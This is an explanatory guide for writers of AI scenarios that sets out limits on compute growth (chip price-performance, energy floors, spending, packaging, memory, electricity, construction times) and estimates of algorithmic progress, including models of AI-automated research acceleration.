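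Epoch AI calculated the performance buyers got per dollar. It multiplied the number of chips of each type sold in each quarter by that type's performance, then divided the total by what buyers spent. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), still listed 49% on 5 November 2026.

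The two results are closer than they look, because Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's figure is 45%, compared with their 41%. Falling precision accounts for little of either figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues count 16-bit operations, except for chips from before 2016, for which they use 32-bit speeds. Epoch AI multiplies operations by their number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A writer can therefore add a gain from lower precision to either rate, as long as the gain stops after precision has halved a few times.

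An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from 2024, was only 30% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues say it was lower because it covered a wider range of devices (170), many of which AI developers seldom use, and because it treated ordinary and Tensor Core performance separately. Their approach makes sense for a scenario about AI developers, who mostly buy the chips that are best for AI, but it means that part of the 41% comes from the one-time switch to Tensor Cores.

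Chip progress is also uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went on Nvidia's H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. A year or so with little improvement is therefore weak evidence that Moore's law has ended for AI chips, whether in a scenario or in reality.

Prices also depend on who is buying. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is largely because Google pays what it costs to have the chip made, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, price-performance would improve for a while even if the chips stayed the same.

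The best chip a developer can buy also depends on export controls. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved foreign customers buy Nvidia's H200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, the best chip available in the US, provides 2.57 times as much processing performance per dollar as the H200. At 49% annual growth, that gap amounts to a delay of almost two and a half years. A scenario with both American and Chinese developers may need a separate starting point for each.

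### Memory and energy

These computing speeds are all theoretical maximums. A chip needs a steady supply of data to reach them, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the processor, has grown by only 23% a year. The number of 16-bit operations available for each byte moved has therefore risen by about a third every year. If this continued for ten years, the number would be about 17 times as high as now, and many processors would spend much of their time waiting for data.

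Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown by about 8% a year, doubling roughly every nine years, and memory shortages can slow it further. A task that consists mostly of moving data would get cheaper at about the 8% rate, even in a scenario where price-performance as usually measured grows by 49% a year. A writer should check whether the important work in the story, such as running millions of AI agents, depends more on arithmetic or on memory.

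Moving data also takes most of the energy. Ho and colleagues give about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from the main memory. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as calculating with it. Chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it.

Computers' energy efficiency, the number of operations per joule, doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Nvidia's best chips have improved faster than this later rate. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the chips' 16-bit operations per joule grew by 55% a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling every 1.6 years. That rate includes the gains from Tensor Cores, so it may overestimate future growth.

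### The physical floor

The laws of physics set a minimum for the energy that an ordinary chip uses. When a circuit erases one bit of information, it releases at least this much heat:

minimum energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. A real transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times more energy to store a bit reliably. Ho and colleagues multiplied the energy of one switch by the number of switches in an operation, somewhere between 30 and 3,000, and added the energy needed to charge the wires. Their central estimate for 4-bit arithmetic is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

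The estimate is very uncertain, because nobody knows how few switches or how little wire a perfect chip would need. In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues estimate that chips could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold over the H100. At 55% a year, chips would reach a 200-fold improvement in about 12 years, or around 2034. At the slower rate, doubling every 2.7 years, they would get there around 2043. If the limit is only 50-fold, chips improving at the faster rate would reach it around 2031.

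None of these is a date for the end of price-performance growth. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of computation, so a dollar could buy more computation even if chips stopped becoming more efficient, as long as they became cheaper to make. Transistors could also stop getting cheaper to make long before chips reach their physical limit.

The floor also applies only to circuits that turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional chips as quickly approaching practical limits and examines reversible circuits, which would recover much of that energy. Because these circuits would require substantial changes to chip design, they are a poor basis for a scenario that ends in the early 2030s, unless the story explains who developed them and when.

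### Past predictions of the end

Engineers and economists have often predicted the end of Moore's law. How well they did depends largely on which version they had in mind.

A post on Design & Reuse (2014) said most predictions at the time had Moore's law ending in 2020 at the 7 nm node. The post argued that it had already ended at 28 nm, because later transistors would be smaller but not cheaper. Factories have since gone well past 7 nm, so the common prediction was wrong about size. If Shah is right, the post was more accurate about cost, though Intel's figures suggest otherwise. In about 2016, Intel's Bill Holt said a new chip technology would have to come into use within four or five years, and named tunnelling transistors and spintronics as candidates. TSMC's plans up to 2029 still rely on nanosheet transistors, a new shape for the existing technology.

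Some predictions of obstacles also failed. In the early 2000s the industry's official roadmap projected that leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues point out that a later study estimated leakage's share at under 2% in 2014. Some optimistic predictions were wrong too. In 2005 Intel expected larger wafers to reduce processing costs at the 22 nm node, but it introduced that node in 2012 without the larger wafers.

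In 2011 the National Research Council warned that chips with many processors would reach new limits within a few years because of their total power use. The warning was partly right, since ordinary processors improved slowly in the following years. But Nvidia's designers let their chips use more power, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, and customers were willing to pay for the cooling.

In 2020, Flamm expected computing costs to fall much more slowly than before and thought that software might replace hardware as the main source of progress. He had good evidence for Intel processors and memory chips. But six years later, he and three other researchers found that Nvidia's 16-bit performance per dollar had grown by 41% a year.

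Forecasters were fairly accurate when they predicted the end of one mechanism, such as faster clock speeds, but those who went on to predict slow progress in computing as a whole underestimated the alternatives. Fewer alternatives remain now, since designers have already achieved much of the gain available from lower numerical precision. Still, a writer who ends Moore's law in a scenario should explain why larger packages, new circuits and lower profit margins do not make up for it.

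### Three settings

The following rates are for price-performance, adjusted for inflation. The last two columns show how much more computation a dollar buys after five and ten years.

| Setting | Growth per year | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 49% | 1.7 years | 7.3 times | 54 times |
| Slowed | 17% | 4.4 years | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
| Stopped | 0% | none | 1 time | 1 time |

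The continued setting uses Epoch AI's current figure, which also matches the improvement from the P100 to the GB300. The calculation is worth repeating with the 41% from Del Sozzo and colleagues, because the small difference compounds. After ten years, a dollar would buy about 31 times as much instead of 54.

The best precedent for the slowed setting is Intel's desktop processors after Dennard scaling ended, when their annual growth in speed fell to 17%. Flamm measured speed, not speed per dollar, so this figure is only an approximation, but it seems a reasonable one for AI chips. TSMC's plans imply that density will grow by less than 10% a year, and better circuits and packaging could plausibly provide the rest of the 17%.

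The stopped setting assumes that the cost per transistor stays flat, as Shah says it has since 28 nm, and that designers have run out of other improvements. Zero growth is a deliberate simplification, since performance per dollar grew by 6% a year even during the flat period of 2023 and 2024, partly because the H100 became slightly cheaper. A writer who considers zero too strict can use 6%, which multiplies performance per dollar by 1.8 over ten years.

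A chip that no longer improves might also lose its high profit margin as competitors catch up. The gap between Google's costs and Nvidia's prices suggests that this could lower prices by a factor of up to 2.5 over a few years. The writer should either include this price drop or explain why Nvidia can keep its prices high.

Neither the slowed nor the stopped setting should begin immediately. TSMC has already scheduled its nodes and packages for 2028 and 2029, so some improvement until then is close to predetermined. A scenario written in 2026 can use the continued rate until the end of 2029 and switch to a lower one in 2030. An earlier stop would need a cause outside the technology, such as a war that closes TSMC's factories.

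## Setting the limits on money, factories and electricity

If chips stop improving, developers can still get more computing power by buying more chips or running them for longer. Almost three-quarters of the recent growth in training compute came from doing this. How long developers can keep doing it depends on money, chip factories, memory, electricity and construction times.

### Where the growth came from

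The compute of a training run is roughly

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × length of the run

Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018 for the largest models. The number of chips grew by 69% a year, the length of runs by 53% and the speed of each chip by 41%. Together, these make training compute grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is a little higher, at 4.2-fold, because one or more of the three numbers is missing for many models. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found 41% growth, but in speed per dollar rather than speed per chip, so the match is a coincidence.

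Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. Chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is under way, so at some point a developer would do better to wait and start a shorter run with better ones. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* a year. A run of *L* years that must finish on a fixed date has to start *L* years earlier, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of *g*ᴸ. The result is proportional to *L* / *g*ᴸ, which is largest when

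*L* = 1 / ln *g*

Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year and the growth of price-performance at 1.35, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If runs keep lengthening at their recent pace, they will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If Moore's law ended but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, *g* would fall to 3 and the best length would rise to 10.9 months. Developers could then train for about 27% longer, but they could make this gain only once.

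Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute grows about 2.4-fold a year, the product of 1.69-fold growth in the number of chips and 1.41-fold growth in their speed. If chips also stop getting faster, compute grows only 1.69-fold a year. To keep compute growing 4.2-fold a year, a developer would have to triple its number of chips every year in the first case and more than quadruple it in the second.

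### Epoch AI's audit of 2024

To check whether developers could get that many chips, a writer can copy the method of Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). For each input, the paper estimates the supply in 2030, the share one developer could get, and the largest training run that share would allow.

The electricity estimate started with about 40 gigawatts (GW) of US data-centre capacity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. At 15% growth a year, capacity would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one training run, which could then draw about 8 GW. If the size of training runs grew fourfold each year, a run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations and need about 6 GW.

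| Input | Supply for one developer in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity at several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments and similar units) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

The researchers also checked whether the minimum time for each training step would limit the size of a run, but it allowed runs of at least 3 × 10³⁰ operations. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be possible, and that electricity would probably be the first limit to hold growth back, followed by chips.

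The electricity estimate is sensitive to growth in capacity because AI gets only what other services leave over. If US capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, which the researchers also considered realistic, it would reach about 71 GW. That would leave 11 GW for AI and about 3 GW for the largest run. The estimate also depends on chips becoming four times as energy-efficient by 2030, as the researchers expected. Without that improvement, the 6 GW run would need about 24 GW, far more than the 8 GW available. A scenario in which chip efficiency stalls should therefore have electricity run short sooner.

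The 80% share for one training run now looks too high, because Epoch AI later estimated that AI's electricity use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. With a third of the company's power, the largest run could draw only 3.3 GW. Even so, in a paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, which Longterm Wiki summarises, Epoch AI forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

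The audit also mostly did not cover whether investors would pay for runs this large. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By late 2026, some analysts considered money a tighter limit than electricity.

### Capital spending

The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reports that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects AI revenue from data centres to reach at most $3.6 trillion.

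Even this expensive plan implies a sharp slowdown in spending growth. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending has to grow by only about 17% a year to total $6 trillion over the next four years. By comparison, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects capital spending by the largest technology companies to rise by about 75% in 2026 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

The IEA also points out that companies can no longer pay for all these data centres from their own funds, so construction depends on lenders and investors. Some lenders are already nervous. In October 2026 the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell to distressed levels, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble*. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market irrational and said the company's signed contracts more than covered its debts.

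In November the chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the firm now expects spending of $758 billion in 2028, 28% below its earlier forecast, and $923 billion in 2030, 40% below. Spending would grow by about 10% a year between 2028 and 2030. SemiAnalysis attributed the cut mainly to slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers and tighter financing, and put less weight on construction delays.

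A 40% cut in spending does not mean 40% less computing power, because SemiAnalysis also lowered the prices it expects Nvidia to charge. UDN's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈* reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of AI servers' power demand in 2030 by 34%, which is probably a better, though still rough, guide to the lost computing power.

Other analysts disagree about how serious the slowdown is. UDN reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI capital spending to peak as early as the first half of 2027. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, questioned the size of SemiAnalysis's cut. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*, he pointed out that only ten days earlier SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 GW of data-centre capacity behind SpaceX's plans for 2027. Futurum considers plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled. In August, Dell'Oro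 Group's *Data Center IT Semiconductors and Components Market to Surpass $1.8 Trillion* (2026) raised the company's forecast for 2030, but that forecast covers a wider market, including storage and ordinary processors.

One developer's spending shows roughly when money must start to limit the growth of compute. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $160 billion a year in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. The 2028 figure is 84% of what SemiAnalysis expects the whole world to spend on accelerators that year. Anthropic's total includes costs besides accelerators, but growth this fast can hardly last beyond 2028.

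Anthropic's existing contracts imply much slower growth. The company has disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and expects to incur about half by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic can sign more contracts, so a writer should treat this figure as close to a minimum if the company can pay.

### Chips and packaging

DIGITIMES forecasts that chip makers worldwide will ship 15.8 million AI accelerators in 2026 and 26 million in 2027, a rise of 65% (UDN, *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*). Supply is still well below demand. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If the number of chips grows 1.65-fold, each chip must be about 1.5 times as powerful on average to sustain 2.5-fold growth. Without better chips, the computing power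 sold each year would grow by 65% instead of 150%.

A developer can also get more chips by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even if the total stopped growing, the three together could expand their compute three- to fivefold, but only if they took all of everyone else's.

One obstacle is advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. In its 2024 audit, Epoch AI reported that TSMC planned to package 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and to expand by 60% a year through 2026. At that rate, TSMC would package nearly 90,000 a month by the end of 2026. Yet the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, still lists packaging among the bottlenecks it expects to last for years, according to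 Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

Analysts disagree about what will run short after that. In 2024 Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to be the main obstacles, because AI chips would take only about 20% of the most advanced wafers. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says he expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

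A rough calculation supports Patel's date. Suppose that AI chips took 20% of advanced wafers in 2026 and that their number grows by 65% a year. Epoch AI assumed that total wafer output would grow by 5% to 20% a year. At those rates, AI chips would need every advanced wafer by about 2030 or 2031. In practice the shortage would start earlier, because phone makers will not give up all their chips, and earlier still if each AI chip contained more silicon.

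Export controls mostly affect who gets the chips. After the US tightened its rules in late 2026, DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000. It expected no effect on sales before the end of 2026, because Nvidia could sell the chips to other customers.

### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply the processor with data quickly. The IEA expects a shortage of HBM to last until at least the end of 2027. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put memory at nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. If memory prices doubled, a chip's components would cost nearly two-thirds more, and price-performance could fall even if the chip's performance stayed the same.

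The growth rates explain the shortage. If the number of AI chips grows by 65% a year and the memory in each chip by 23%, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, total demand for memory doubles every year. Epoch AI's audit cited one analyst firm's estimate that HBM production would grow by 45% a year until 2028. That estimate is old, and manufacturers may have expanded faster since, partly by converting factories that made ordinary memory, which they can do only once per factory.

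The outlook after 2027 is less clear. In the same interview, Patel warned of an enormous memory crunch, but his firm has since cut its forecast of 2028 HBM demand by 30%. Dell'Oro Group expects memory prices to moderate by 2030. A scenario can reasonably treat the shortage as fixed through 2027, but the shortage in 2028 depends on how many chips developers can still afford.

### Electricity

Data centres of all kinds now have a capacity of about 120 GW worldwide, and the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* projects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. About three-quarters of the addition would serve AI. The IEA also uses satellite images to track 93 large sites built for AI, whose capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when construction is complete.

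The IEA forecasts that data centres will consume 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, slightly more than the 950 in its earlier report. That is an average of about 114 GW, less than half of the 240 GW that data centres could draw. A writer who treats this average as capacity will understate how much power the grid has to be able to deliver.

Electricity supply is already a limit in some places. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the whole grid can supply at its peak. Some developers plan to build their own gas power stations to avoid waiting for a grid connection. In August 2026, these plans totalled about 180 GW in the US, but Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) reports that late deliveries of gas turbines will delay most of this capacity. The IEA's earlier report estimated that only 15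 to 27 GW of on-site gas might power data centres worldwide by 2030. Only about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building. A site that relies on its own gas needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses.

Patel, by contrast, says that power will not be a problem in the US, and the cost of electricity supports his view. Epoch AI estimated in its audit that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030, even if developers paid for all the necessary power stations. But turbines take time to arrive however much developers pay, and in 2024 new power stations in the US were already waiting five years on average for a grid connection. Electricity is therefore likely to delay projects more than it limits their final size. In a scenario, a developer might have enough power in 2032 for a training run it wanted to start in 2029.

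### Construction times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the growth of compute will slow because bigger projects take longer to plan and build. Developers used to rent a few chips, but now they need new data centres and chip factories. They also expand in steps to see whether one increase pays off before financing the next.

Suppose each step increases compute tenfold and the developer waits for the results before starting the next. Compute then grows tenfold a year if a step takes one year, 3.2-fold a year if it takes two, and 2.2-fold a year if it takes three. Developers can start a step before they finish the last one, but then they have to borrow money before they know whether the previous investment worked.

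So far the largest sites show little sign of this slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold growth a year). The record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), according to its *AI data centers*. Computing power has grown faster because chips have become more efficient. If chips stopped getting more efficient, computing power at the largest site could grow only as fast as its electricity supply.

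SemiAnalysis now expects delays to 5.8 GW of US data-centre capacity that developers had planned to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Large data centres take roughly one to five years to build, while new transmission lines can take three to five times as long. A scenario written at the end of 2026 should therefore not rely on a major new transmission line opening before 2030 unless work on it has already begun.

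### Filling in the form

For each ceiling, the writer should record a number, the date when it could bind, a level of confidence, and a signpost that would show whether the estimate is right. A ceiling binds in the first year that the story needs more than the number allows. The writer should include a high-confidence ceiling in every scenario of the set, because it is close to a predetermined element, and vary a low-confidence one between scenarios. The entries below illustrate this for a scenario written in December 2026, and their confidence levels are rough judgements.

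| Ceiling | Date | Confidence | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs of about 9 months | 2027 | Medium | Length of the newest runs |
| World spending of $758 billion a year on accelerators | 2028 | Low | AI developers' revenue, bond prices of companies that rent out chips |
| 26 million accelerators a year | 2027 | Medium | Quarterly shipments, TSMC's packaging capacity |
| All advanced wafers | 2030 or 2031 | Low | ASML's deliveries, AI's share of TSMC's wafers |
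| HBM supply | Now to the end of 2027 | High | Memory prices |
| 240 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide | 2030, earlier in some regions | Medium | Turbine deliveries, waiting times for grid connections |
| One to five years to build a large data centre | Now | High | Opening dates of the 93 AI sites |

The tightest limit sets the growth rate in each year. The writer should not add up the effects of all the limits, because a shortage of one input reduces demand for the others. If investors stopped lending in 2027, for example, developers would order fewer chips, and the memory shortage might end early. A scenario in which money and memory are both very scarce in 2028 needs a separate cause for each, such as a fall in AI revenue and an accident at a memory factory.

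## Setting the limit on algorithms

When money, chips and electricity run short, developers can still improve AI with better algorithms. A scenario needs a rate for this progress, and published estimates range from about threefold to tens of times per year. It also needs a rule for how that rate changes when developers can no longer expand the compute they use for experiments. Researchers also disagree about this effect, which largely determines how much the end of Moore's law would slow AI down.

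### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same result, such as a test score. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used how accurately a model predicts text. They fitted a curve to results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the 3 that Epoch AI uses. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

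Measuring progress by text prediction misses much of what developers now work on. After initial training, they train models further to reason, follow instructions and use tools, which can raise test scores a lot without making the model better at predicting text. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore puts many tests on one scale of capability and compares the training compute of models with equal scores. Its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

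The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2025 it estimated that the compute needed to match an existing capability was falling by a factor of tens each year. Catching up is easier than going first because a follower can train on the leader's outputs, copy published methods and skip the approaches that failed. A writer can use this rate to work out when a small group could match last year's best model, but it probably overstates the leader's rate of progress.

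The assumed rate of algorithmic progress also affects how much a chip slowdown matters. Suppose training compute used to grow 4.2-fold a year and now grows 1.69-fold, because runs have stopped getting longer and chips have stopped getting faster. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute then grows at 64% of its old pace, measured in doublings per year. If they improve 30-fold, it grows at 81%. A higher estimate attributes more of past progress to algorithms, so the loss of chip improvements slows growth less. It doesn't imply that AI will improve faster than it has been improving, since past progress is the same whatever caused it.

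### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates usually treat an algorithmic gain as a fixed multiplier that works equally well for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

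Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. With this effect included, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than usually estimated.

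Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may then come from growth in compute. Suppose the advantage of modern methods doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, that advantage grows by a factor of about 1.54 a year. If measured algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, new ideas contribute the remaining factor of 1.95. The total falls to about 2.3 if compute grows only 1.69-fold a year, and to 1.95 if compute doesn't grow.

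The size of this effect is hard to predict because so much of it comes from one invention. The next important method might also work best at large scale, or it might help small models just as much. The writer should decide which, especially if small groups or academic laboratories play a part in the story.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test new ideas, but if AI systems took over the thinking, a developer could have far more ideas without buying more chips. This might lead to a software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more chips. The developer might also end up with many more ideas than it has the chips to test.

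Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this into an equation. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

yearly improvement in algorithms = *θ* × *A*ᵃ × *F*ᵇ

*A* is the current quality of algorithms, *F* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. If *a* is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. If *b* is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Research effort combines experiment compute *K* with the labour *L* of people and AI systems:

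*F* = [*γ* × *K*ᵖ + (1 − *γ*) × *L*ᵖ]¹ᐟᵖ, where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *γ* reflects the importance of compute. The crucial number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1 and have equal weights, and AI then makes labour 100 times as plentiful. If *σ* is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, it less than doubles, no matter how much labour is added.

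An intelligence explosion, meaning explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, requires different things in each case. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. They get these conditions:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| *σ* above 1 | *a* + *b* > 1 |
| *σ* equal to 1 | *a* + (1 − *γ*) × *b* > 1 |
| *σ* below 1 | *a* > 1 |

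They consider the last condition implausible, because if it held, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. An elasticity below 1 therefore nearly rules out a software-only explosion.

The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate is 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 28% more compute per employee.

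But experiments also get bigger. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers produces no extra progress without more experiments.

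Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier-experiments version, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where an explosion requires the implausible condition.

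In the frontier-experiments version, a hardware stall would not by itself slow algorithmic progress. If training runs stop growing, experiments near the frontier stop growing too, so the same chips can run as many of them as before. But the stall would prevent AI researchers from speeding up progress much. In the version where raw compute counts, a stall removes one source of growth, but AI labour can make up for it. Algorithms can therefore keep improving in a scenario where chips do not, even if the writer thinks experiments are the bottleneck. Algorithmic progress would slow mainly if a developer kept enlarging its training runs by taking chips away from experiments.

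### Whether automated researchers could do without more chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that AI already does all the research and ask whether its improvements to software add enough research capacity to produce the next ones. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. However, the next improvement takes more work because the easier discoveries have already been made.

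The balance depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If AI labour is the only input and duplication is not a problem, then

time for the next tenfold gain = time for the last one × 10ᵏ, where *k* = (1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady pace. If it is 1.2, each tenfold gain takes about a third less time than the one before, and progress accelerates even without new chips. If it is 0.8, each tenfold gain takes 78% longer than the one before.

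Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating all research labour as interchangeable. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

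Tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. With *s* for the share of such tasks, and unlimited AI labour for everything else,

maximum research effort = human researchers / *s*ᵏ

In Tadepalli's calibration, *k* is about 2.6. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort at most sixfold. If it can do 90%, the maximum is about 370-fold. But when the number of chips is fixed, automating more tasks spreads them over more work, so capability gains without efficiency gains also run out. A software-only explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

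Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). He derives the capability figure from the growth of METR's time horizon. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. The result depends most on the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this speed differ by a factor of about ten, so the difficulty of measuring it is also a large part of the dispute over acceleration.

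The 49% would be easy to misuse in a scenario because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training. If experiments are also a bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's less favourable version, the probability should be lower. A September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues also distinguishes capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on directly measuring how progress responds to its inputs, which requires fewer assumptions but makes historical data harder to use.

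### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI is already speeding up its own development. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on about 15 interviews and on internal data about training compute, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. Besides reporting the 1.9-fold acceleration in test scores, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

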